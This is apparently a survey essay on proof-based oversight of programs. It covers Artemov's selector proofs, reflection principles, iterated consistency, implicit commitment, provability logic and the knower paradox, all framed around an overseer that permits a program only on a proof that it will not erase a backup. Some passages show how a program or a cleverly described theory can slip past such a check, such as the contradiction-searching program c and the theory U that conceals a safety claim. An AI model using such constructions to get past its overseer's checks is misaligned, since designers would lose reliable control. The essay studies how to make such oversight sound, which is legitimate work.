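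The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck had raised a similar objection in an April 2019 message, which Artemov (2019) quotes and answers in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. Heck considered the claim that for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of a contradiction. A weak fragment of Peano Arithmetic proves this claim even about Peano Arithmetic with "0 = 1" as an extra axiom. Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood him, and that his paper mentioned this notion only to contrast it with his real proposal. Heck (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that Artemov's paper had only proved the same weak claim informally. Heck's version has no selector, but the easy method supplies one, so requiring a selector doesn't answer the objection.

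Gadsby, who doesn't take sides on Artemov's philosophical claim, gives a criterion that explains why the simple method works. Let F(x) be a condition that a finite computation can check. Then T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then F(x) holds for every x". Gadsby allows any selector that T can prove to halt. The conditional is enough because, for any x, if F(x) holds, T can prove it by computation, and if F(x) fails, then by the conditional T is inconsistent, so T proves F(x) anyway. When F(x) is "x is not a proof of a contradiction in T", the conditional becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves.

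The criterion is harder to meet when the sequence concerns a different theory. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019 that Peano Arithmetic has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. By Gadsby's criterion, such a proof would let PA + Con(PA) prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's theorem. A selector proof in T that another theory W is consistent shows that W is consistent if T is. Such proofs could help designers extend the overseer's theory without adding a risk of contradiction.

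### Artemov's informal requirement

Artemov accepts that the simple method proves the schema but denies that it proves consistency. If x did contain a contradiction, the method would still return a proof that it didn't, which he calls a fake proof. He therefore requires the selector to come from a meaningful mathematical argument that D cannot end in a contradiction. Formalizing the argument then only confirms that it uses no axioms from outside the theory. In his survey, he concedes that this requires an informal judgment but replies that the traditional view does too. A Rosser proof of a sentence is a proof with no earlier proof of the sentence's negation. Many theories can prove that no Rosser proof of a contradiction exists, but logicians don't count this as proving consistency because they judge that the formula expresses something else. Heck had used the same comparison to argue against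 Artemov that the schema is too weak to be useful.

The reply is partly fair, since nobody can choose a formula for consistency without judging what it means. But to apply Artemov's requirement, we must judge whether an argument is sound, and we can't do that unless we already trust its axioms. His preferred construction works for any theory in the language of arithmetic that contains Peano Arithmetic, and no step assumes that the theory is consistent. We can try it on Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "0 = 1", taking D to be the one-line proof "0 = 1". The selector copies that line, proves that it is true in the sense of Tr_n, proves that it is not true in that sense, and concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of D. This is a correct proof in that theory, but its conclusion is false. We can dismiss it only because we know that the axiom is false. PA⁺ also has a selector proof of its own consistency,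 built by the same construction, and an ordinary proof of the sentence stating that it is inconsistent.

Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on "how much trust we invest into T itself". This makes it hard to accept another of his conclusions, that someone who proves a Π1 sentence in Peano Arithmetic can now rely on its instances without separately assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The selector proof establishes that each C(n) has a proof. To conclude that C(n) is true, we must rely on those proofs, which means relying on the consistency of Peano Arithmetic. Grobner, who extends the method to many more theories, draws the more modest conclusion that selectors give uniform control over proofs but do not, in general, let us infer truth from provability.

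### Letting the overseer act on selector proofs

As long as the overseer permits a program only on a proof of Safe(a) in T, selector proofs make no difference to which programs it permits. Its designers could change the rule, however. Let Safe_n(a) mean that a does not erase the backup in its first n steps. Under the new rule, the overseer also permits a if it receives a selector proof, with a primitive recursive selector, of the sequence Safe_0(a), Safe_1(a), Safe_2(a), …

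The new rule lets the overseer permit the program c, which it could never permit under the original rule. This program erases the backup if it finds a contradiction in T. The selector for c simulates n steps. If c hasn't erased the backup, the selector writes out the simulation as a proof of Safe_n(c). If c has erased it, c must have found a contradiction in T, and the selector derives Safe_n(c) from that contradiction.

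This rule is as reliable as the old one. Suppose the overseer permitted *a* because of a selector proof, and *a* erased the backup at step 5,000. T would prove that s(5,000) is a proof of Safe_5000(*a*), and by explicit reflection T would prove Safe_5000(*a*). A consistent T can't prove this false sentence, for the same reason as with ordinary safety proofs, so the designers still need only assume that T is consistent.

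The gain is limited to programs that T could prove safe with Con(T) as an extra axiom. If T is Peano Arithmetic (PA), Kurahashi and Sinclaire's observation shows that the overseer must still refuse a program that searches for a contradiction in PA + Con(PA) and erases the backup if it finds one.

T also can't prove that the new rule is sound. If T proved that every program with a selector proof is safe, it would also prove Safe(c), and therefore Con(T). The designers have to justify the rule by reasoning outside T, from the assumption that T is consistent. The main difficulty with Artemov's claim about self-verifying AI is that a system can produce a proof about each of its own derivations, but the justification for acting on those proofs has to come from outside the system.

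An overseer that acts only on ordinary proofs in T still lacks the general statement when it considers a fast procedure F whose approvals don't all rest on one finite list of axioms. If the overseer has checked a million full proofs, T proves a million instances of explicit reflection, one for each proof. But when F approves the next program without supplying a proof, explicit reflection has no text p to apply to.

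## Stronger reflection principles and what each one costs

A proposer who sends only a proof that Safe(a) is provable also gives the overseer no text p to check. The overseer then has Prov(Safe(a)) as a theorem of T and needs a principle to get from there to Safe(a). The four main candidates, from weakest to strongest, are the reflection rule (a rule of inference), the axiom Con(T), local reflection, and uniform reflection. The stronger ones let the overseer conclude more but require more of T.

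### The reflection rule

The reflection rule lets the overseer infer φ once it has a proof in T of Prov(φ). It is weaker than the axiom Prov(φ) → φ because it doesn't apply when Prov(φ) is only an assumption. The rule therefore doesn't give T the conditional Prov(φ) → φ, which Löb's theorem would turn into a proof of φ.

If T is Σ1-sound, the rule adds no theorems. Prov(φ) is a Σ1 sentence, so if T proves Prov(φ), then Prov(φ) is true and φ already has a proof in T. The rule only saves the overseer from searching for that proof.

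The rule can make other consistent theories inconsistent. For example, PA⁺, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, is consistent but proves Prov(⊥) about itself, so adding the rule lets it derive ⊥.

T can't prove that the rule is harmless, even when it is. For ⊥, the claim is that if T proves that ⊥ is provable, then ⊥ is provable, written Prov(Prov(⊥)) → Prov(⊥). This has the form Prov(χ) → χ, with Prov(⊥) as χ, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves Prov(⊥), which no Σ1-sound theory does.

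### Why consistency is enough for "never" properties

Safe(a) is a Π1 sentence, and a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves this for safety claims about programs. If T proved Safe(a) but a erased the backup at some step, the computation up to that step would yield a proof in T that a erased it, so T would be inconsistent.

T can also carry out this argument about itself. To do so, it needs to prove that every true Σ1 sentence has a proof in T. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, calls this fact provable Σ1-completeness and notes that a weak fragment of arithmetic already establishes it. (The derivability condition D3 is the special case in which the Σ1 sentence is Prov(φ).) For any Π1 sentence φ, T can then reason as follows:

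1. Suppose that Prov(φ) holds and φ is false.
2. The negation of φ is then a true Σ1 sentence, so Prov(not φ) holds.
3. By D2, Prov(φ) and Prov(not φ) together give Prov(⊥).
4. So if Con(T) holds, Prov(φ) implies φ.

T + Con(T) therefore proves Prov(φ) → φ for every Π1 sentence φ. Conversely, this schema implies Con(T), because ⊥ counts as a Π1 sentence and Prov(⊥) → ⊥ is equivalent to Con(T). In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note that a very weak arithmetic proves the corresponding equivalence for a class of sentences much like Π1.

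The four steps also work when φ contains a variable. T + Con(T) therefore proves, as a single theorem, that for every program a, if T proves Safe(a), then a is safe. This also justifies granting the request to accept a fast procedure F in place of full proofs, provided T proves that F approves a program only when a safety proof exists. T + Con(T) then proves that every program F approves is safe. The theory T₁ from the discussion of Löb's theorem, which has a separate axiom Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a) for each program, has the same theorems as T + Con(T).

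Adding Con(T) to T can still cause a contradiction, even when Con(T) is true. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then so is PA⁺, which makes Con(PA⁺) true, but PA⁺ proves the negation of Con(PA⁺). The designers must therefore also be sure that T + Con(T) is consistent. To track these assumptions, let Con₁ be Con(T), and for each n ≥ 1 let Conₙ₊₁ be the sentence that T + Conₙ is consistent.

An overseer that checks full proofs of "never" properties needs Con₁ to be true. If it also acts on proofs of Prov(Safe(a)), it needs Con₂ to be true, whether it uses the reflection rule or the axiom Con(T). Con₂ is enough because T + Con(T) proves Safe(a) whenever T proves Prov(Safe(a)), and a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence. Nothing weaker is enough, because if Con₂ is false, T proves Prov(⊥) and therefore Prov(Safe(h)) for the program h that erases the backup at its first step.

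For PA⁺, Con₁ is true and Con₂ is false. For a Σ1-sound theory T, all of these sentences are true, because adding a true Π1 sentence π to T leaves it Σ1-sound. Suppose T + π proves a Σ1 sentence σ. Then T proves "π is false or σ holds", which is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence and is therefore true. Since π is true, σ is true.

A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, but the designers then need a reason to trust that theory. Kang and Kim accept that this regress has no end, but they see a benefit in relying on Con(T). Each new program raises a new safety question, while all proofs in T depend on the same consistency claim, which logicians have studied for a century.

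### Promises that something will happen

A consistent theory can still prove false claims that a program will eventually do something. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic and answers a user's query once it finds one. PA⁺ proves that the program will answer. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it never will, but no finite wait can refute the theorem.

Σ1-soundness rules out such false promises, because "the program answers this query" is a Σ1 sentence. It also covers "the program answers every query", since a proof of the general claim yields a proof for each query. It doesn't cover a promise that the program eventually stops writing to the disk for good, which has the form "there is a step such that, at every later step, the program does not write to the disk".

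If the overseer receives only a proof that such a promise is provable, the axiom Con(T) won't generally let T derive the promise. T would need Prov(φ) → φ for Σ1 sentences φ, which is a stronger assumption than Con(T). Taking φ to be Prov(⊥) gives Prov(Prov(⊥)) → Prov(⊥). Together with Con(T), this implies Con₂, the statement that T doesn't prove its own inconsistency. If T + Con(T) is consistent, it can't prove Con₂, by Gödel's second theorem.

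*The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) discusses how reflection restricted to a class of sentences corresponds to a stronger notion of consistency, and shows how to write each restricted principle as a single sentence. For Σ1 sentences, uniform reflection amounts to the claim that T would stay consistent if we added every true Π1 sentence to its axioms. Kolmakov notes that this also gives uniform reflection for sentences such as "the program answers every query".

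### Local reflection and repeated consistency

Local reflection is the schema Prov(φ) → φ for every sentence φ. It lets an overseer act on a proof of Prov(φ), whatever form its safety condition takes. The instance for φ is false exactly when T proves φ and φ is false, so all the instances are true only if T is sound.

For "never" properties, local reflection amounts to assuming consistency repeatedly. Con₁ is the instance for ⊥. Con₂ follows from Con₁ and the instance for "Con₁ is false", which is that if T proves Con₁ false, then Con₁ is false. Since Con₁ is true, T doesn't prove it false, so T + Con₁ is consistent, which is Con₂. The same argument gives Con₃ from Con₂, and so on. By a theorem of the logician Goryachev, T with local reflection proves exactly the same Π1 sentences as T with all the axioms Con₁, Con₂, Con₃, …. *Slow Reflection* (2016) uses the derivation above to prove a variant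 of this theorem.

A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and each sentence in this list implies the earlier ones. So whenever T with local reflection proves Safe(a), T with a single axiom Conₙ also proves it, for some n. The theorem also implies that local reflection is consistent with T exactly when every Conₙ is true. Every Conₙ is true if T is Σ1-sound, even if T proves a false sentence of a more complicated form. Local reflection would then add a false axiom, but the "never" properties that the extended theory proves would still be true.

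Designers who need to prove only one kind of sentence may not need the whole schema. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) gives a theorem of Lev Beklemishev that covers many classes of sentences. For example, reflection for Σ1 sentences proves the same Σ1 sentences as reflection for all sentences. The theorem does not cover Π1, because reflection for Π1 sentences is equivalent to Con(T), whereas full local reflection also proves Con₂, which is a Π1 sentence.

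### Uniform reflection

Local reflection gives separate axioms for φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Uniform reflection combines them into one sentence for each formula φ, "for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n) holds". Over a weak arithmetic, this schema is equivalent to "if every φ(n) is provable, then every φ(n) holds". Kolmakov derives the first schema from the second using explicit reflection, "if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n) holds". T proves that every instance of this, for every p and n, is provable. By the second schema, every instance therefore holds, which is uniform reflection.

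A selector proof lacks this inference. Schmerl compares uniform reflection to the ω-rule, which lets us infer "for every n, φ(n)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …. Peano Arithmetic with the ω-rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic, but no machine could check a proof with infinitely many premises. Uniform reflection replaces the premises with one finite proof that each of them is provable.

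For Safe(a), Con(T) already gives the general statement about all programs, so uniform reflection matters mainly for more complicated properties. For example, if T proves that for each n, T can prove that a program answers query n, then with uniform reflection we can conclude that the program answers every query.

Uniform reflection can create a contradiction where local reflection does not. Suppose we extend a sound theory with a new predicate P(n), read as "the backup is readable on day n", and add the axioms P(0), P(1), P(2), … along with an axiom stating that the backup is unreadable on some day. The result is consistent because a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and those can all hold if the unreadable day comes after all the days they cover. The new axioms prove nothing new about numbers alone, so the theory is still Σ1-sound, and by Goryachev's theorem we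 can add local reflection to it without contradiction. But the theory proves that every P(n) is provable, so uniform reflection implies that the backup is readable every day, which contradicts the last axiom. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, uses an example of this kind against the claim that anyone who knows a theory can come to know its reflection principles.

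| Principle | Form | What the overseer can conclude | What it adds to T | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection rule | From a proof of Prov(φ), infer φ | φ, once T proves that φ has a proof | Nothing, if T is Σ1-sound | It makes PA⁺ inconsistent |
| Con(T) | Not Prov(⊥) | For all programs a at once, Safe(a) from Prov(Safe(a)) | Prov(φ) → φ for every Π1 sentence φ | It contradicts T if Con₂ is false |
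| Local reflection | Prov(φ) → φ, for each sentence φ | Any single claim φ from Prov(φ) | The same Π1 theorems as Con₁, Con₂, Con₃, … together | It contradicts T if some Conₙ is false, and it adds a false axiom if T is unsound |
| Uniform reflection | For every n, Prov(φ(n)) → φ(n), for each formula φ | "Every φ(n) holds" from "every φ(n) is provable" | For Peano Arithmetic, induction up to the ordinal ε₀ | It contradicts some theories that are compatible with local reflection |

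### How much Peano Arithmetic can prove about itself

Peano Arithmetic already proves uniform reflection for each finite list of its own axioms, so an overseer that reasons in it needs a new axiom only when the list is infinite. *A uniform characterization of Σ1-reflection over the fragments of Peano arithmetic* (Freund, 2015) covers the fragments IΣₙ, which restrict the induction axioms to formulas of complexity n. It shows that for n ≥ 2, uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences over IΣₙ is equivalent to the claim that a certain computable function has a value for every input. The function for a larger n grows faster.

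Peano Arithmetic proves the claim for each n separately, but it can't prove in a single theorem that all these functions have values for all inputs. Every proof in Peano Arithmetic is a proof in some IΣₙ, so that theorem would let Peano Arithmetic prove Σ1 reflection for itself, contradicting Löb's theorem. A program that reads n and x and computes the n-th function at x therefore always finishes, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it does. Adding uniform reflection for Peano Arithmetic makes this provable.

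In 1968 the logicians Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy found exactly how much uniform reflection adds to Peano Arithmetic. Their result uses ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Later ordinals include ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε₀ is the first one that we can't build from 0 with addition and powers of ω. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name, and a program can compute which of two names stands for the smaller ordinal.

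Induction up to ε₀ is the principle that if a property holds for an ordinal whenever it holds for all smaller ones, then it holds for every ordinal below ε₀. Over Peano Arithmetic, this principle is equivalent to the schema expressing that Peano Arithmetic is sound. *Kreisel-Lévy-type theorems for Kripke-Platek and other set theories* (Shu and Rathjen, 2022) states this equivalence and proves an analogue for a weak set theory.

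So designers can ask whether an ordering of finite names supports induction instead of asking whether everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true. The two assumptions are equally strong, but the one about the ordering can be stated without mentioning proofs. Reflection is also connected to induction in weaker theories. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) reports Daniel Leivant's result that fragments of Peano Arithmetic such as IΣₙ match restricted reflection over a weaker theory, Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, so some familiar induction axioms are reflection principles in another form.

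### Repeating the step indefinitely

The designers could also keep adding reflection for each theory they reach. Alan Turing studied such progressions of theories in 1939, and they can continue through the ordinals. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds reflection for stage ω, and so on. *Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency* (Beklemishev, 1995) extends Goryachev's theorem to these sequences. If the ordinals are named in a natural way, α rounds of local reflection prove the same Π1 sentences as ω^α rounds of adding consistency, so two rounds of local reflection prove the same Π1 sentences as ω² rounds of consistency.

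Turing also proved that, for every true Π1 sentence, some version of stage ω + 1 proves it. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that this result depends on how we describe the stages. To add reflection for a theory, we need a formula that picks out its axioms, and different formulas can pick out the same axioms even when T cannot prove that they do.

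A simple example shows how such a formula can conceal a safety claim. For any program a, let U be the theory with these axioms:

- every axiom of T
- for each n from 1 on, the false sentence "0 = n", if a erases the backup at its n-th step.

A machine can recognise these axioms, since it needs to run a for only n steps to check whether "0 = n" is one of them. T proves that U is inconsistent if a ever erases the backup, so T also proves Con(U) → Safe(a).

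If a is harmless, U has the same axioms as T. A designer who believes that T is consistent might then add Con(U) and get a proof of Safe(a). But to know that U is the same theory as T, the designer must already know that a is harmless. For h, U contains the axiom "0 = 1", so Con(U) is false. Turing's proof relies on a related trick in the description of stage ω.

Turing conjectured that his progressions of local reflection would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that progressions of uniform reflection do, but Turing's don't. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes Feferman's method, which imitates the ω-rule by repeating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen description of an ordinal. Pakhomov and colleagues give sharp bounds on the number of rounds needed. If any computable description of the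 ordinal is allowed, ω + 1 rounds suffice for true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, …", and ω² + 1 rounds suffice for true sentences with two more quantifier alternations.

These theorems don't give an overseer a usable method, because they provide no way to find the right description without already knowing whether the sentence is true. No single computable description works even for all true Π1 sentences, since it would produce a consistent, computably axiomatized theory that proves them all, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Feferman also found systems of descriptions along which uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a system is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths.

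### What could justify a stronger principle

Since T doesn't prove these principles about itself, the designers need some other reason to adopt them. Feferman suggested in 1991 that accepting T already provides one. He described reflection principles as a way to generate stronger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Philosophers now call this the implicit commitment thesis, which holds that anyone who accepts a theory is also committed to statements it doesn't prove, such as its consistency or soundness.

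*The implicit commitment for arithmetical theories* quotes a complaint by Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh that philosophers had done little work on what entitles us to accept reflection principles. Horsten has since proposed an answer in *On Reflection* (2021), which argues that by reflecting on a theory we already accept, we can gain warranted belief in its consistency without a justification for that belief. Halbach objects that soundness needs a proof, since logicians have made serious mistakes even in formulating systems of pure logic. An overseer's designers should share his caution, because being entitled to trust T would not protect the backup if T were inconsistent.

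Łełyk and Nicolai try to derive the commitment from two weaker-looking principles:

- If a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, then accepting the second theory brings at least the commitments of the first.
- If a weak theory verifies that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … are all axioms of a theory, then anyone who accepts that theory is committed to "for every n, φ(n)".

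Their argument starts from explicit reflection, which T proves for each particular proof and sentence. Adding the instances for one formula φ to T as axioms doesn't change what T proves, so by the first principle the commitments stay the same. Every sentence "if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" is now an axiom, so by the second principle, anyone who accepts T is committed to the general statement for all p and n, which is uniform reflection for φ.

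Neither principle is strong on its own. The first holds trivially if a theory's commitments are just its theorems. For theories such as Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms follow a fixed pattern, the second adds nothing beyond the theorems either. But together they assume much of what is in dispute, because the added axioms let the second principle turn infinitely many separate theorems into a universal statement. For example, the theory about the readable backup has every P(n) as an axiom, so the second principle commits anyone who accepts the theory to "for every n, P(n)", even though the theory refutes that statement.

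Another doubt comes from the philosopher Walter Dean, who argues that a reflection principle may conflict with the reason for accepting a theory. For example, William Tait identified Primitive Recursive Arithmetic with finitary mathematics. Someone who accepts that theory because it contains all and only finitary reasoning has no obvious reason to accept a principle the theory doesn't prove. *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* replies that such positions are compatible with a weaker form of the thesis, in which accepting a theory commits us to a fixed set of minimal soundness requirements.

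Another objection, for which Halbach refers to the logician Cezary Cieśliński, is that the thesis would commit people who accept bad theories to contradictions. In Halbach's first example, anyone who accepts PA⁺ would be committed to its consistency, which PA⁺ refutes. We could reply that nobody should accept PA⁺, but his second example is harder to dismiss. He adds to Peano Arithmetic a predicate "true" that also applies to sentences containing that predicate. Its axioms seem natural. For instance, the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. This theory proves nothing false about numbers.

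Halbach then repeatedly adds the axiom that everything the previous theory proves is true. Neither the finite stages nor stage ω, which combines them, prove anything false about numbers, but stage ω + 1 is inconsistent. Designers who checked every earlier stage for false arithmetical theorems would find no sign of the problem. The failure depends on the unusual truth predicate. If we start from a sound theory of arithmetic and use the natural description of each stage, uniform reflection adds only true axioms, so every stage is consistent.

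Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is a delusion. In his view, when we accept a reflection principle for Peano Arithmetic, we rely on an informal soundness proof and forget what it assumed. To make that proof precise, we add a truth predicate for sentences of arithmetic, with axioms stating how the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of its parts, and allow induction for formulas that contain the predicate. The extended theory proves that all the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. By induction on the length of proofs, it then proves that every theorem of Peano Arithmetic is true.

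This is a better reason to adopt reflection than the bare fact that the designers accept T, because it identifies the extra assumptions. It also doesn't work for PA⁺, since one of its axioms is false. Designers who want to enforce only "never" properties can use much less of the argument. They need Con₂ to be true before they add Con(T), and the truth of T's axioms is more than enough to establish that.

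## Why provability is not knowledge

An overseer might log Safe(a) as "certified" once it has a proof. People who read the log will probably take this to mean that the overseer knows a is safe, and conclude that a is safe. That inference relies on factivity, the property that whatever anyone knows is true. If someone was certain of a claim that turns out to be false, we say that they didn't know it.

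A sentence can be provable in a fixed theory T and still be false. For example, PA⁺ has the false sentence "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" as an axiom, so it proves that sentence in one line. Even if T is sound, it can't prove that it is, by Löb's theorem. So an overseer that reasons in T can't in general conclude that a is safe from "T proves that a is safe", as people can from "I know that a is safe".

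We can compare provability and knowledge exactly in modal logic, which extends propositional logic with a symbol □ that can go in front of any formula. In provability logic, □A means that T proves A. In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, it means that some agent knows A.

### The laws of provability

The logic GL, which takes its name from Gödel and Löb, has these axioms:

- all tautologies, such as "A or not A"
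- distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A

GL also has two rules. Modus ponens takes us from A and A → B to B, and necessitation takes us from a theorem A to □A. Necessitation and distribution are the derivability conditions D1 and D2 in modal form, and GL proves □A → □□A, which is D3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's axiom first appeared in this form in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

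We read a modal formula in arithmetic by replacing each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and each □ with Prov. For example, Löb's axiom with ⊥ for A becomes "if T proves Con(T), then T proves a contradiction", which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Every reading of a theorem of GL is a theorem of T. Robert Solovay proved the converse for Peano Arithmetic in 1976. If every reading of a formula is a theorem of Peano Arithmetic, then GL proves the formula. GL therefore contains every law of provability that Peano Arithmetic can prove, provided we can write the law with □ and the propositional connectives. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states a stronger version, in which a single choice of sentences for the letters turns every formula that GL doesn't prove into a sentence that T doesn't prove.

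A program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although no program can decide this for Peano Arithmetic. GL also describes provability in set theory and any other Σ1-sound theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. A stronger theory would let the overseer prove more programs safe, but the laws in GL would stay the same. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report a proof of Solovay's theorem that they completed in Lean in April 2025. To their knowledge, it is the first machine-checked proof of the theorem.

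Factivity, □A → A, is not an axiom of GL, and GL proves an instance of it only when it proves A itself. For example, GL does not prove □⊥ → ⊥, which fails in a small model. A model consists of worlds with arrows between them, and □A holds at a world if A holds at every world its arrows lead to. GL proves exactly the formulas that hold throughout every finite model in which no arrow leads from a world to itself and, whenever arrows lead from one world to a second and from the second to a third, an arrow also leads from the first to the third. In a model with one world and no arrows, □⊥ holds because no arrow leads to a world where ⊥ fails. But ⊥ itself doesn't hold, so □⊥ → ⊥ fails.

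In epistemic logic, arrows lead from each world to the worlds that the agent's knowledge there does not rule out. Knowledge never rules out the actual world, so every world has an arrow to itself and factivity holds everywhere.

### True laws that T can't prove

If T is sound, every instance of factivity, □A → A, is true under every reading in arithmetic. The logic GLS consists of the theorems of GL, all these instances, and whatever follows from them by modus ponens. Solovay proved that for Peano Arithmetic, the theorems of GLS are exactly the formulas that are true under every reading, whether or not the theory can prove them.

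For example, "not □□⊥" means that T doesn't prove its own inconsistency. GL doesn't prove this formula, but GLS does, using □□⊥ → □⊥ and then □⊥ → ⊥. Saitou and Noguchi have also checked a general version of this: GLS proves A exactly when GL proves A from the factivity instances □B → B for the boxed formulas □B in A. Proving any single claim in GLS therefore takes only finitely many such instances.

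GLS has no necessitation rule. If it had one, we could infer □(□⊥ → ⊥) from □⊥ → ⊥, which would falsely mean that T proves Con(T). Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and factivity would give ⊥. Designers who trust T can reason in GLS about what T proves, but they can't assume that T can reproduce their reasoning.

The usual logics of knowledge keep both factivity and necessitation. S4 has distribution, factivity, both rules and positive introspection, □A → □□A, meaning that an agent that knows A knows that it knows A. S5 adds negative introspection, meaning that an agent that doesn't know A knows that it doesn't. Provability in a sound theory T satisfies every axiom of S4, but necessitation fails when applied to factivity. Negative introspection fails even as an axiom. Its instance for ⊥ is that if T doesn't prove a contradiction, then T proves that it doesn't, which contradicts Gödel's second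 theorem.

### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that the difficulty extends beyond provability, so we can't get all the properties of S4 just by choosing a better standard of certification. *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* discusses their work as a variant of the epistemological approach to the puzzle about a teacher who announces a surprise exam, and compares their theorem to Alfred Tarski's theorem on the indefinability of truth.

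Let K(φ) be a formula that applies to the number of a sentence φ, and read it as "the overseer certifies φ". Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, gives the assumptions that Kaplan and Montague added to Peano Arithmetic, for all sentences φ and χ:

- K(φ) → φ
- K(K(φ) → φ)
- if Peano Arithmetic proves φ → χ, and K(φ) holds, then K(χ) holds.

The fixed-point lemma supplies a sentence κ that is equivalent to "the overseer certifies that κ is false". A contradiction follows:

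1. κ ↔ K(not κ), by the fixed-point lemma
2. (K(not κ) → not κ) → not κ, from line 1
3. K(K(not κ) → not κ), by the assumption that the overseer certifies factivity
4. K(not κ), from lines 2 and 3, because Peano Arithmetic proves line 2
5. κ, from lines 1 and 4
6. not κ, from line 4 by factivity

Line 2 holds because κ implies K(not κ), which together with K(not κ) → not κ implies not κ. The proof uses factivity itself only at line 6. By line 5, the overseer has certified "not κ" although κ is true, so any overseer that certifies its own factivity and accepts the consequences derivable in Peano Arithmetic will certify a falsehood. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) observes that when knowledge is a predicate of sentences, believing in one's own soundness is enough to cause this problem.

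Montague published a version with fewer assumptions in 1963. No consistent theory that contains Peano Arithmetic can have K(φ) → φ for every φ together with necessitation, the rule that takes us from a theorem φ to K(φ). The proof uses a sentence δ that is equivalent to "the overseer does not certify δ":

1. δ ↔ not K(δ), by the fixed-point lemma
2. K(δ) → δ, by factivity
3. not K(δ), from lines 1 and 2
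4. δ, from lines 1 and 3
5. K(δ), from line 4 by necessitation, which contradicts line 3

If the overseer certifies every theorem of T, then T can't prove every instance of factivity. This argument needs only D1, whereas Löb's theorem needs all three derivability conditions. The result therefore holds however certification works, and whether or not the consequences of certified sentences are also certified.

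A log without necessitation can avoid the contradiction. For example, if "certified" means "on this list of fifty theorems of T", then T proves K(φ) → φ for every φ, because T proves each sentence on the list and can check that any other sentence isn't on it. But δ is a theorem that isn't on the list, and the overseer can't add new theorems without changing what "certified" means.

### Self-reference

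S4 and S5 have factivity and necessitation, yet they are consistent. We can check this by reading □A as A. Every axiom then becomes a tautology, and modus ponens and necessitation lead only from tautologies to tautologies. But δ ↔ not □δ becomes δ ↔ not δ, which is a contradiction, so S4 and S5 can't prove δ ↔ not □δ for any formula δ.

The difference is that K applies to a number, and in arithmetic we can build a sentence that describes its own number. The symbol □ instead goes directly in front of a formula, and a formula can't contain itself. If we add δ ↔ not □δ to S4 as an axiom for some letter δ, Montague's five lines produce a contradiction.

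Alexander and Pedersen (2023), in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, study the knower paradox by taking "This sentence is known to be false" as an axiom. They show that the system becomes consistent again if it keeps factivity but no longer assumes that the agent knows factivity. To make sure that a different choice of background axioms wouldn't bring the paradox back, they prove the result for a class of them, which includes distribution together with positive introspection.

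GL, by contrast, has fixed points. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if every p in a formula A(p) is inside the scope of a □, then there is a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ A(B). When A(p) is "not □p", B is "not □⊥", so a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is also equivalent to Con(T). GL can have these fixed points because it lacks factivity. The same conflict arises in other logics. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (Onoprienko and Vereshchagin, 2026) shows that an existing logic that combines propositions with problems such as "find a proof of A" is incompatible with fixed points.

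Gorbow tries to keep self-reference, necessitation and a form of factivity. His system has a truth predicate Tr as well as K, and its factivity axiom is "for every sentence s, K(s) → Tr(s)". If the system proves Tr(φ), we may infer φ, and if it proves φ, we may infer Tr(φ), but it doesn't prove Tr(φ) → φ for every φ. So from the assumption K(φ) we can derive Tr(φ), but in general not φ. The inference from Tr(φ) to φ resembles the reflection rule, which also applies only to theorems.

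### Do S4, S5 and KD45 fail for reflective agents?

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief are unsuitable for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Besides S4 and S5, he discusses KD45, the standard logic of belief, which has positive and negative introspection but replaces factivity with the axiom that an agent never believes both A and not A.

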